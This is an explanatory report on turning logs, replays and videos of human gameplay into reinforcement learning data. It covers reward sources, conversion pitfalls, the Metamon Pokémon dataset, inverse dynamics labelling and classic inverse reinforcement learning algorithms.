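# Learning rewards from human play: turning gameplay logs into training data for reinforcement learning

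## What does it mean to learn a reward from records of human play?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, indicating how well it is doing. The agent usually gathers its own experience by trial and error, but human players leave similar experience in replay files, server logs and screen recordings with the key presses attached. Learning rewards from human play means turning these records into training data for an agent and, where they contain no reward, inferring from the play what the reward might have been.

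The obvious alternative to learning a reward is to have the agent copy the players. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes copying as learning how an expert carries out a task, and reward learning as learning why the expert acts that way.

### The vocabulary, in one small game

Suppose a player walks through a dark maze with a lamp that lights only the squares next to her. She can step up, down, left or right. She gets 1 point for each coin she collects and 5 points for reaching the exit, which ends the game.

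The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including the whole map, where she stands, and whether the coin is still there. The *observation* is the part of the state that she can see, which in this game means the lit squares. Two corners of the maze may look identical by lamplight but require different moves. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this problem perceptual aliasing, and the usual remedy is to let the agent remember what it saw earlier. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Part 1*, warns that writers in the field often use the symbol for the state where the agent has only an observation.

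Each step she takes is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "at this junction, right with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2". A *trajectory* is one episode of play written as an ordered sequence of observations, actions and, where available, rewards. A very short one might look like this:

| Step | Observation | Action | Reward | Reward after discounting (γ = 0.9) |
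|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passage leading up | Up | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Coin to the right | Right | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Passage to the right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Exit above | Up | 5 | 3.645 |

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

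Without discounting, the player's total is 6 points. With γ = 0.9, the coin, one step away, counts for 0.9, and the exit, three steps away, counts for 0.9³ × 5, or 3.645, so the return is 4.545. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a game that never ends, and it favours quick routes. In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning* with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and an agent at the start of the maze would have no reason to prefer any direction. If the length of the game is known in advance, γ can be 1. Because both the game and the policy may involve chance, the usual aim is to maximise the *expected* return, the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

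A person's trajectory becomes a *demonstration* when someone uses it as training data, even if nobody recorded it for that purpose. Most people whose games are in server logs were not trying to teach anyone.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward column in the table above was easy to fill because the maze has a built-in score. Many gameplay records have no reward column, so the rewards must come from another source.

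When a game logs its own reward, the reward doesn't have to be learned. In poker, for example, every hand ends in a payout. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from expert play, uses an agent trained only on the payout as its standard opponent. It calls this reward "sparse", meaning that most actions earn nothing and the reward arrives late. A logged score is a reliable record, but it covers only what the game's designers chose to count.

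A person or a program can also add the reward afterwards. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) builds on an approach in which people rate or compare pieces of behaviour. Their judgements train a *reward model*, a function that assigns a number to a state, or to a state and an action, in place of the unrecorded reward. The model can then score far more behaviour than people have time to watch.

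A program can instead supply the reward by a fixed rule. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a case from a racing game in which the developers had little footage and no access to internal variables such as speed or collisions. They trained an encoder to sort video frames into a limited set of discrete states, then listed the states and state-action pairs that occurred in good players' footage. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a listed state and a larger one if it also took the matching action. With two expert episodes, the agent reached lap times close to those of professional players. When the footage came from overly cautious drivers, the agent picked up their style too. The procedure rewards the agent for resembling the drivers, without estimating what they wanted. Because part of the reward is for matching actions, the method is close to copying.

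The remaining possibility is to infer the reward from the behaviour itself. Suppose we had a few hundred episodes from the maze, without the score. If players regularly leave the short route to pick up a coin, the coin must be worth something to them. The single episode in the table isn't enough to show this, because the coin may have been on the player's way to the exit. An inferred reward can also be useless for training. *Hybrid-AIRL* gives an example from MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb a hill. An agent trained on the reward inferred by an older method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, never learned to switch direction. With the reward from the paper's own method, the agent reproduced the expert's rocking and reached the goal.

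Only the added and inferred rewards involve a learned reward model, and the added reward does not always need one. All of these routes can produce the same kind of dataset, a list of states, actions and rewards, which a training algorithm processes in the same way regardless of where the rewards came from. But the rewards can be wrong in different ways. A logged score may be exact and still leave out something that matters, ratings include the raters' mistakes, and an inferred reward depends on what the analyst assumed about the players.

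### Three families of method

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy on pairs of observations and actions. It is ordinary supervised learning, the technique behind programs that label photographs. The observation is the input, the player's action is the correct label, and training adjusts the policy until its predictions match. It does not use rewards, even if the log contains them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. It also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, whose policy network was first trained on human demonstrations. The known weakness of cloning is that small errors can lead the agent into situations that no player recorded.

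*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes trajectories without rewards and infers a reward function that would explain them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on that reward. In practice, most methods alternate between the two tasks, adjusting the reward, training a policy to maximise it, and repeating, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). Unlike cloning, inverse reinforcement learning therefore usually needs a copy or model of the game in which to try out policies. Infinitely many reward functions are compatible with the same play, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. The algorithms differ mainly in how they select among these functions.

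*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, to train a policy that seeks high return. The agent plays no further games during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from older "off-policy" methods, which reuse stored experience but keep adding to it as the agent plays. The players need not have been good, because the rewards show which of their actions led to good results. But the method cannot test an action that nobody tried, so its success depends heavily on *coverage*, or how fully the dataset contains the states and actions that a good policy would need.

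These labels overlap. Murphy's survey classifies behaviour cloning as a very simple kind of offline reinforcement learning, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning. The methods can also be combined, with inverse reinforcement learning filling in the missing rewards and offline reinforcement learning then training on the completed data.

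### "Reward imitation"

"Reward imitation" has no settled definition. Here it means learning what the players were scored on or aiming for, then training an agent to obtain that instead of copying the players' actions. The reward can be logged, added or inferred.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses a similar idea, measuring success by how well a learner matches the demonstrator's reward, regardless of whether their actions match. It also argues that demonstrations alone cannot reveal the true reward, and that recovering the reward is harder than learning a good policy. On this view, an agent could do as well as the players without anyone finding out what they were trying to achieve. Reward imitation is therefore distinct from inverse reinforcement learning, which may be one way to achieve it.

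Research on animal behaviour has older terms for this contrast. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) explains that an animal *imitates* when it reproduces a demonstrator's movements and *emulates* when it tries to reproduce the result of those movements. Which one it does can depend on how much of the cause and effect it can see. In one experiment, an opaque box hid how the tool released the reward, and the subject repeated every action it had watched. Reward imitation is closer to emulation in this sense, so its name is slightly misleading.

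What a player is scored on can also differ from what she aims at. A player who likes exploring may walk down every passage of the maze and finish with a poor return. An agent that learns from the logged points will treat her detours as waste, while one that learns from a reward inferred from her play may learn to value unvisited squares, as she does. Which agent is better depends on whether its maker wants a high score or a companion that plays as people do.

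### Why anyone wants the reward

One reason is that rewards can be hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, uses the example of driving. A programmer would have to list everything that matters, from red lights to pavements, and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. An agent will exploit whatever the formula omits. In the racing project described above, an earlier agent trained on a reward for speed improved its lap times, but it zigzagged along the straights and overshot the corners.

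Even a game that tracks times and positions may need a separate reward for training. GT Sophy, an agent that races at superhuman level in *Gran Turismo* while following the rules of motorsport, learned from a handwritten reward function that reinforcement learning specialists and game designers had refined over time, according to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025). The handwritten reward did eventually produce a superhuman driver, and there are also substitutes for handwriting other than human play. The same paper tests a system that generates ten candidate reward functions per round and trains agents on the five most promising. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model repeatedly resets the weights of a reward function based on statistics about how the agent played. The case for learning from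 play is strongest where people can show what they want more easily than describe it, and where the records already exist.

The other reason is that a reward may let an agent outperform the people it learns from. An agent built to copy people is generally not meant to do better than they do, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, although some methods try to correct for poor demonstrations. If everyone in the log takes 17 steps to the exit, an agent that copies them will also take 17. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit has an incentive to take a 15-step route if it can find one.

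A learned reward can also apply in places the players never visited. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* compares two ways of learning from a driver how to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no example to follow at a junction the driver never passed. A learner that infers a preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs can plan a new route. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose footstep planner used a reward recovered from expert demonstrations, which let it generalise to different terrain.

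Inferring the reward from play can make it hard for an agent to surpass the players. The original formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, looks for a reward under which the expert's policy is already optimal. If the search succeeds, no agent can beat the expert by that measure in the same game, because the method treats every mistake as a preference. The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell named imperfect experts as an important problem for later work. Inferring a reward that an agent can use to outperform the expert requires a different *behavioural model*, meaning a different assumption about how a person's actions depend on the reward they pursue. A logged score avoids this problem because the value of the exit does not depend on how well anyone walked towards it.

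## How is a log of play turned into states, actions and rewards?

A logged score can train an agent only after someone has worked out which action earned each point. Few developers design their logs with this in mind. A log may hold timestamped key presses, a list of events as a spectator would have seen them, or only video. Each of these must be converted into trajectories, the sequences of states, actions and rewards that a training algorithm needs.

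### The conversion, in order

Suppose a player hunts for treasure in a game where a coin is worth 10 points and a chest 50. She takes four actions: she walks to the coin, picks it up, walks to the chest and opens it. The server logs her score before the first action and after each one, giving 0, 0, 10, 10 and 60.

The first job is to split the log into episodes. A match or a battle makes a natural episode. The return adds up rewards only within one episode, so if the player hunts through three rounds in an evening and a programmer leaves them joined, the chest in the third round counts as a distant result of her first step in the first round. Some datasets use episodes much shorter than a match. *AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides about 5,028 hours of play from 42 games into 5,476,222 episodes, an average of 3.3 seconds each if none overlap. Each episode is a clip paired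 with a written instruction, so it usually ends long before the match does.

The programmer then rebuilds what the player could see. *STARDATA* (2017), a collection of 65,646 replays of the strategy game StarCraft, contains the full game state every three frames, but StarCraft players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. An agent trained on the full state would know where the enemy's army is, which it will not know in a real match, and a human player's scouting trips would look like wasted moves. To get the player's observations, the programmer has to delete whatever was out of sight at each moment. Other logs contain less than the player saw, so the programmer has to get the missing part from somewhere else, as in the Pokémon battles below.

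Inputs and frames also need to be aligned so that the frame for each step shows the game just before the player acts. If the frame is slightly late, it already shows the effect of the action, and a policy trained on it learns to recognise what the player did instead of deciding what to do. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) addresses this during recording, using a purpose-built recorder that keeps the screen, keyboard and mouse on a single timeline.

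A turn-based game has an obvious time step, but researchers must choose one for a real-time game. Zhang and colleagues recorded their own footage at 16 steps a second and kept the 20 steps a second of some footage they borrowed. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 200-millisecond steps, or five a second, to combine its own recordings with those from four public datasets. Its format allows combined actions, so a player who jumps and then shoots within one step may appear to do both at once. Shorter steps preserve the order but add many steps in which the player does nothing.

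The time step also affects how heavily future rewards are discounted, because the discount factor γ applies per step, not per second. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 13% of its value at 20 steps a second and about 61% at five. To keep the same discount per second when moving from 20 steps a second to five, a programmer should lower γ to 0.99⁴, or about 0.961.

Each action then becomes a fixed set of numbers. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a gamepad with 16 on-or-off values for the buttons and four continuous values for the two joysticks. Zhang and colleagues list which keys and mouse buttons are down and how far the mouse moved horizontally and vertically. The same numbers can mean different things for different players. One player's jump button may be another's crouch button, and the same hand movement turns the view further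 at a higher mouse sensitivity. Ouyang and colleagues convert mouse movement into distance on the screen to remove the difference in sensitivity. Magne and colleagues accept differences in both button assignments and sensitivity as noise.

With the steps fixed, the reward for each action is the change in score from the moment before it to the moment after:

rₜ = scoreₜ₊₁ − scoreₜ

The five scores give four rewards: 0, 10, 0 and 50. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.9³ × 50 = 9 + 36.45 = 45.45.

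| Step | Action | Score before | Score after | Reward | Reward after discounting | Reward if filed one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Walk to the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Pick up the coin | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | Walk to the chest | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Open the chest | 10 | 60 | 50 | 36.45 | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of a common mistake. Each new score first appears in the log beside the *next* observation, and a badly written program puts the reward there too. Walking to the chest then seems to earn the 10 points for the coin, and opening the chest seems to earn nothing. The 50 points go in a fifth row that has no action. If the program drops that row, the return falls to 8.1. If it keeps the row, the undiscounted total is still 60, so checking the totals will not catch the mistake. Someone has to check individual steps to see whether the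 points are beside the action that earned them.

The end of each episode needs to be marked as either a true ending or a cut-off. Many training algorithms estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. That second part is zero after a true ending, because nothing follows, but unknown after a cut-off, such as a time limit or a lost recording, because the game could have continued. Suppose the recording of the treasure hunt stops just as the player reaches the chest, and the programmer marks this as a true ending. Walking to the chest is then worth 0, instead of the 0.9 × 50, or 45, it was worth in the full record.

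Finally, some episodes are too damaged to use, and discarding them usually biases the dataset. If one step in a thousand is unreadable, about 96% of 40-step episodes remain usable but only 37% of 1,000-step episodes do, so short games are overrepresented. It is therefore worth recording which episodes were discarded. The *SC2EGSet datasheet*, which documents a set of StarCraft II tournament replays, describes a log for each tournament that lists both the replays that were processed successfully and those that failed.

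### RLDS and Minari

Researchers often store the result in one of two formats. Google Research's *RLDS* (2021) represents an episode as a sequence of steps, each with an observation, the action the player then took, the resulting reward and a discount. Minari, the format in the Farama Foundation's *Dataset Standards*, stores each episode as a separate group of arrays in an HDF5 file, a file type with internal folders.

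| Content | RLDS | Minari |
|---|---|---|
| What the player saw | `observation` | `observations` |
| What she did | `action` | `actions` |
| What she got for it | `reward` | `rewards` |
| Episode boundaries | `is_first`, `is_last` | One group per episode |
| True ending | `is_terminal` is true | `terminations` ends in true |
| Cut-off | Last step has `is_terminal` false | `truncations` |

The formats differ in how they handle the final observation. The treasure hunt has five observations but only four actions. In Minari, the array of observations is one item longer than the other arrays, and `rewards[t]` belongs to `actions[t]`. In RLDS, the fifth observation gets its own step. According to the RLDS documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the action, reward and discount in a terminal step are meaningless, so a program that reads the terminal step as an ordinary one will train on an action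 nobody took. Training algorithms also differ in how the fields must be aligned, so Google Research supplies tools for shifting them relative to one another.

Either format can hold human play. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, has an RLDS version of 50 human demonstrations of a door task, with 39 numbers per observation, 28 per action and a reward at every step. But a shared format standardizes only the names of the fields. Choi and colleagues criticize RLDS for not defining what the fields contain, so one dataset's `action` may be a key code and another's a joystick angle. They wrote their own format for desktop games, with fixed definitions for screen, keyboard and mouse events.

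### Metamon: Pokémon battles rebuilt from the spectator's view

Pokémon Showdown is a website where thousands of people a day fight battles with teams of Pokémon. On each turn, each player either chooses a move for the Pokémon on the field or switches to another member of the team, and the last player with a Pokémon standing wins. A player knows her own team in full but sees her opponent's only as the battle reveals it. The site's replays show the battle as a spectator sees it, with both teams hidden at the start, so they leave out what each player knew about her own team.

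Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, built a platform called Metamon that converts these replays in four stages:

1. *Simulate.* The software runs through the log from the spectator's view and adds each newly revealed detail to an estimate of the two starting teams.
2. *Infer.* At the end of the battle, it fills in whatever never came to light, using statistics on which Pokémon, moves and items people use together.
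3. *Backfill.* It picks one player and writes her completed team back into every earlier turn, allowing for changes during the battle. The opponent's team stays as the spectator saw it.
4. *Convert.* It puts the result into the format that an agent receives when it plays live on the site.

The software then repeats the last two stages for the other player. Backfilling a player's own team gives the agent no unfair hindsight, because the player knew that team from the first turn. Doing the same for the opponent's team would give the agent information that the player did not yet have.

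In a 2018 battle that the paper uses as an example, one player's Piloswine revealed only one move, Earthquake, and the software guessed the other three. Her Jynx revealed only its name, so the software had to guess its item, ability and all four moves.

Each observation in the finished trajectory consists of 87 words of text and 48 numbers. It covers the player's own team but only the opponent's Pokémon currently on the field, so an agent must remember the ones it saw earlier. The nine possible actions are numbered from 0. The first four are the active Pokémon's moves in alphabetical order, and the other five are switches. The same number can therefore mean different things on different turns. Action 1 was Earthquake while Piloswine was on the field, but could be another move for a different Pokémon.

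The first version of the dataset contained about 950,000 trajectories from 475,000 battles, one for each side. They had 38 million steps, or roughly 40 per trajectory. The dataset has since grown, and *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) released more than 4 million trajectories rebuilt from human battles. Much of the growth came from adding a recent, more popular version of the game.

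The replays record who won but contain no step-by-step reward, so Grigsby and colleagues computed one:

R = r_hp + ½ r_stat + r_faint + 100 r_win

The first term, r_hp, compares the health that the player's active Pokémon gained or lost with the change in the opponent's, on a scale where full health is 1. The second, r_stat, does the same for conditions such as sleep and paralysis. The third, r_faint, is the number of opposing Pokémon knocked out on that turn minus the number lost. The last, r_win, records the win or loss and outweighs the other terms, which are there to reward helpful moves well before the battle ends.

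On the third turn of the 2018 battle, the player's Politoed used Surf and the opposing Relicanth went from full health to 33%. By the end of the turn, Politoed had gone from full health to 48%. The health term is therefore 0.67 − 0.52, or 0.15. No Pokémon fainted or changed condition, so 0.15 is the whole reward. The final turn earned 101.91, of which 100 was for winning. With a γ of 0.999, the value used in most of the paper's tests, a win 40 steps away still counts for about 96, so the agent has little reason to trade victory for a few points of health. But the small terms did have some influence, as the trained agents tended to prolong lost battles with healing moves.

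The paper labels the reward for action 0 "Reward #1". Minari's arrays pair action 0 with reward 0, so copying the paper's numbering into them would match action 0's reward with action 1, the same mistake as in the treasure hunt.

The first release of the Metamon dataset came with fixed observations and rewards. Later releases store the full reconstructed states, according to the dataset page, so a researcher can apply any reward function to each pair of consecutive states. For example, a researcher who thinks the health term encourages stalling can remove it and recompute every reward without parsing the replays again.

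### What goes wrong in the reconstruction

A wrong guess about a team can make a good decision look like a bad one. Suppose an expert uses a weak attack because her Pokémon has no stronger one. If the software guesses that the Pokémon had a stronger attack, the trajectory shows her ignoring it. Grigsby and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of spectator logs, although better guesses would reduce the problem. Their first version also estimated teams without accounting for changes over the years in what players favored. They later added information from similar replays.

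Some actions are missing altogether. If a Pokémon is asleep or paralysed, the player still chooses a move, but when the move fails the spectator never learns what it was. This happens too often to discard every battle it affects. The first version of the dataset filled the gaps with predictions from a small behaviour cloning model. Better predictions later helped a small agent that copies actions but had no visible effect on agents trained with rewards. The dataset now flags each missing action and lists the legal actions at every step. The list helps because the website never offers players an illegal action, so an agent that learns only from their choices has no example of an illegal action going wrong.

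The software discards battles that it cannot interpret with confidence. Some involve rare rules that the software does not handle, and others contain ambiguities that even the website's own replay viewer cannot resolve. This leaves gaps that more data cannot fill, because certain situations always lead to a discard. The converted data also omit how many times each move can still be used, because the replays do not give this reliably. In one release, a bug left a placeholder for some items and abilities where the software should have filled in a guess.

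Bias can also come from which replays survive. Showdown deletes the record of a battle after a short time unless someone saves it. People save replays to study them, to share a fun outcome or to document a tournament, so saved battles are unlikely to be typical. Every battle has one winner and one loser, so saving cannot distort the overall win rate, but it can distort which moves seem to lead to wins. For example, if a risky move works in 30 battles out of 100, and players save every success but only one failure in five, the saved replays contain 30 successes and 14 failures, and the move appears to work 68% of the time. These figures are invented and the real distortion may be much smaller, but an agent trained on rewards could not detect it from the replays. For newer battles, Metamon avoids relying on players' choices by downloading records in the 15 minutes before the site deletes them.

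The replay data also has a gap from 2021 to 2024. Metamon's page for the raw replays attributes it to a suspected database failure at Showdown, after which the site made recovered replays of ordinary ranked games private by default. Most replays still available from that period come from tournaments, so they probably overrepresent serious players.

### Recovering the inputs from video

Most gameplay online is video with no record of which buttons the player pressed. An *inverse dynamics model* estimates the missing inputs from frames before and after each moment. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the effect of the input. Across six games, Choi and colleagues found that their model's keyboard accuracy averaged 39% without later frames. It rose to 49% with frames up to 50 milliseconds ahead and 73% with frames up to 100 milliseconds ahead,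 but frames beyond that added little.

The best-known early example is Video PreTraining (VPT), a 2022 Minecraft project by Bowen Baker and colleagues. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model learned from 1,962 hours of play with recorded inputs, then labelled 70,000 hours of web video. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, but it could not label other games because it had learned only Minecraft.

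Choi and colleagues tried to label many games with a single model. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month, and the model trained on such recordings then labeled 1,055 hours of YouTube footage from 20 games. Training it cost about $800 in computing. On six games from its training data, its keyboard accuracy ranged from 61% in Minecraft to 86% in the shooter Brotato, and it did better than models trained on each game alone. The Minecraft figure is lower than VPT's 90.6%, but the two projects may count key presses differently.

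Accuracy fell sharply on games the model had never seen. It was 28% in *Ogu and the Secret Forest*. For *Battlefield 6*, the text of *D2E* gives 63%, but the results table lists 48% for the model without any examples from the game and 59% after further training on it. The model also misjudged the size of mouse movements in *Battlefield 6* by a factor of more than three until it received a short sample of play to show the mouse sensitivity. Researchers using such labels on a new game should therefore record at least a little play with the true inputs, both to adjust the model and to measure how often it is wrong.

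A model with high accuracy can still make serious errors. Pillai and colleagues trained small models on about 25 minutes of the racing game Trackmania and scored five keys separately. Their main measure, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model detects most presses of a key and rarely predicts presses that did not happen. Players accelerate about four times as often as they steer in either direction, so a model that always predicts acceleration looks better than it is.

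| Key in Trackmania | F1, simplest model | F1, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Turn left | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Turn right | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Brake | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Reset to start | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The best model had trouble with the brake, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 94%. The reset key is rarely pressed but important, because it sends the car back to the starting line. If the model misses a reset, a programmer who splits the video by resets will join two attempts into one episode. The same method did worse on *Cyberpunk 2077*, a first-person game with more varied movement. Overall accuracy was still 91%, but the average F1 was 0.62.

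Some inputs have little or no visible effect. A car that brakes in mid-air looks the same as one that doesn't, and steering into a wall may change only the angle of the wheels. When the camera swings round, a reversing car can seem to be driving forwards. Collecting more footage will not resolve these cases, although looking further past the moment of input may resolve some of them.

Pillai and colleagues also found that their model was only slightly better than a policy trained to play the game, which predicts the next key without seeing later frames. A typical policy of that kind scores about 0.9 for acceleration and 0.8 for steering. They suspect that their model partly learned what an average player does rather than what the player in the video did. If so, its labels would suit behaviour cloning better than reward inference, because working out what a particular player wanted requires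 her unusual choices, which the model would replace with common ones.

Magne and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork by finding videos in which the inputs are visible. Some streamers show, in a corner of the screen, a picture of a gamepad that lights up as they press buttons. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such footage from 818 people, matched each video against about 300 controller templates to find the gamepad, and trained a network to read it. They made 8 million training frames with known inputs by pasting controllers in random positions and states onto game footage. On separate recordings with true inputs, the network read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, and its joystick estimates accounted for 84% of the variation in the true positions (R² = 0.84). The researchers then masked the gamepad in the videos, since a policy could otherwise read the player's action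 from the image.

These labels also have timing errors. The on-screen gamepad lags slightly behind the game, so the actions are misaligned with the pictures, though by less than in the one-step slip. This error affects behaviour cloning as well as learning from rewards.

A policy trained on all 71,000 hours predicted "do nothing" too often, so Magne and colleagues kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something in at least half of the time steps. This left 40,000 hours, about 55% of the footage, from more than 1,000 games. The cuts do little harm to a policy that copies short runs of actions, as theirs does. They would cause problems for anyone who later wanted to add rewards, because the return would omit points scored during a deleted stretch. The filter also removes patient play, such as waiting behind cover, which is how players win some games.

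### Large datasets without rewards

The biggest collections of human play contain actions but no rewards. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares game datasets and marks both VPT and NitroGen as having no task goals, no scoring based on the game's internal state and no measure of progress. *D2E*'s recorder saves video, sound, keyboard, mouse and window information, but not the score.

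| Dataset | Human play | Source of the actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamon, by Grigsby and colleagues | 38 million steps (first version) | Replay logs, with gaps filled by a model | Computed from the battle, mainly win or loss |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of labelled web video | Inverse dynamics model | None |
| NitroGen, by Magne and colleagues | 40,000 hours | Read from on-screen gamepads | None |
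| D2E, by Choi and colleagues | 335 hours recorded, 1,055 hours labelled | Recorder, and inverse dynamics model | None |
| AceAction-5M, by Zhang and colleagues | 5,028 hours | Mostly recorded keyboard and mouse | None described |
| Player-1, by Ouyang and colleagues | 16.4 hours | Existing recordings on a shared grid | None for the human play |

*AceAction-5M* comes closest to describing the players' goals. Its episodes include written instructions at several levels, from whole tasks to single skills such as scouting an entrance or retreating to cover. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, wrote these instructions afterwards from the footage and recorded inputs. Human reviewers approved 95.8% of the instructions they assessed in a sample of 500 trajectories. That figure measures how well the text matches the play, not the accuracy of the key presses. An instruction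 gives the goal of a clip but, unlike a reward, does not score how well each action served it.

Two of the projects get rewards from play by software instead of play by humans. Ouyang and colleagues use human recordings only to start training their agent, then train it further in sixteen artificial games that award points for events such as hits and checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues adapted 568 web games so that software can read progress from each game's internal state at every step, but the players in their dataset are AI models and programs.

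## How can a reward be worked out when the log contains no score?

A log without a score still records which options players took and which they passed up. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from those choices. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes the player already behaves optimally and describes every reward function under which that behavior would be optimal.

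The description compares each action with its alternatives. Let V(s), the *value* of state s, be the expected return of a player who continues from s as she usually does. If the reward depends only on the state she is in, her usual action a₁ is optimal when, in every state and for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and each sum runs over all possible next states. On average, her action must lead to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh, derives this condition from the standard definition of an optimal policy. The reward for the current state appears on both sides and cancels, because she receives it whatever she does.

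A reward of zero everywhere also meets the condition, because it makes every choice equally good. Ng and Russell therefore prefer the reward under which the player's choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. Their first two algorithms need the player's entire policy, including what she would do in situations she never encountered. The third works from sampled trajectories, which are all a log contains.

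### Matching what the player collects

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the player's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are quantities that a programmer lists in advance, such as coins picked up or exits reached. The weights w are unknown. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that it collects on average:

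μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

where φ(s) is the list of features in state s. The expected return is then w · μ(π), each total multiplied by its weight and added up.

In the dark maze from the start of this report, the player reached a coin after one step and the exit after three. With γ = 0.9, her discounted totals are 0.9 coins and 0.729 exits. If a coin is worth 1 and the exit 5, her return is 4.545, as before. If she privately values a coin at 5 and the exit at 1, it is 5.229. An agent with the same two totals gets the same return as she does, whatever the coin and the exit are worth.

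The match can be approximate. If the distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng find such a match as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the player beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
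4. Otherwise, train a policy to maximise the reward with those weights, measure its totals and go back to step 2.

The output is a collection of policies. A designer can examine them and pick one, or the agent can draw one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the player's. The weights from step 2 are used only to find the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng point out that they may not be the player's true weights.

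The paper also gives a formula for how many demonstrations are always enough. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, it gives about 100,000 episodes for a 95% chance of coming within a tenth of the largest possible return. This is a worst case, and many problems need far fewer. For gameplay logs, the feature list is probably the bigger difficulty. If the player likes exploring and no feature measures it, the agent has no reason to explore, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much of the player's reward the features miss.

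### Choosing among the explanations that fit

Different policies can have the same feature totals. Suppose a maze has three routes, two of them with one coin each, and the player collects a coin in half her games. An agent can match her average without ever using one of the coin routes, even though the totals give no evidence that she avoids it.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the most evenly spread distribution over trajectories that still matches the totals. Entropy is the measure of spread. In the three-route maze, each coin route gets a probability of 25% and the route without a coin gets 50%. In a game without chance events, the general solution is

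P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a trajectory, f_ζ its feature counts, θ the reward weights and Z(θ) the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. A player who follows this model usually does well but sometimes makes mistakes, so the method can fit imperfect play.

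Fitting the weights means maximising L(θ), the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories. For a single trajectory,

ln P(ζ | θ) = θ · f_ζ − ln Z(θ)

As the weights change, the first term changes at the rate f_ζ, the counts in the record. The second changes at the rate of the average counts that the model predicts. Averaged over the log, the gradient is therefore the observed counts minus the expected ones:

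∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

Here f̃ is the average feature count in the recorded play. If the players collected more coins than the model predicts, the weight on coins goes up. Training stops when the recorded and predicted counts are equal, so this method also matches features, but it arrives at a single distribution.

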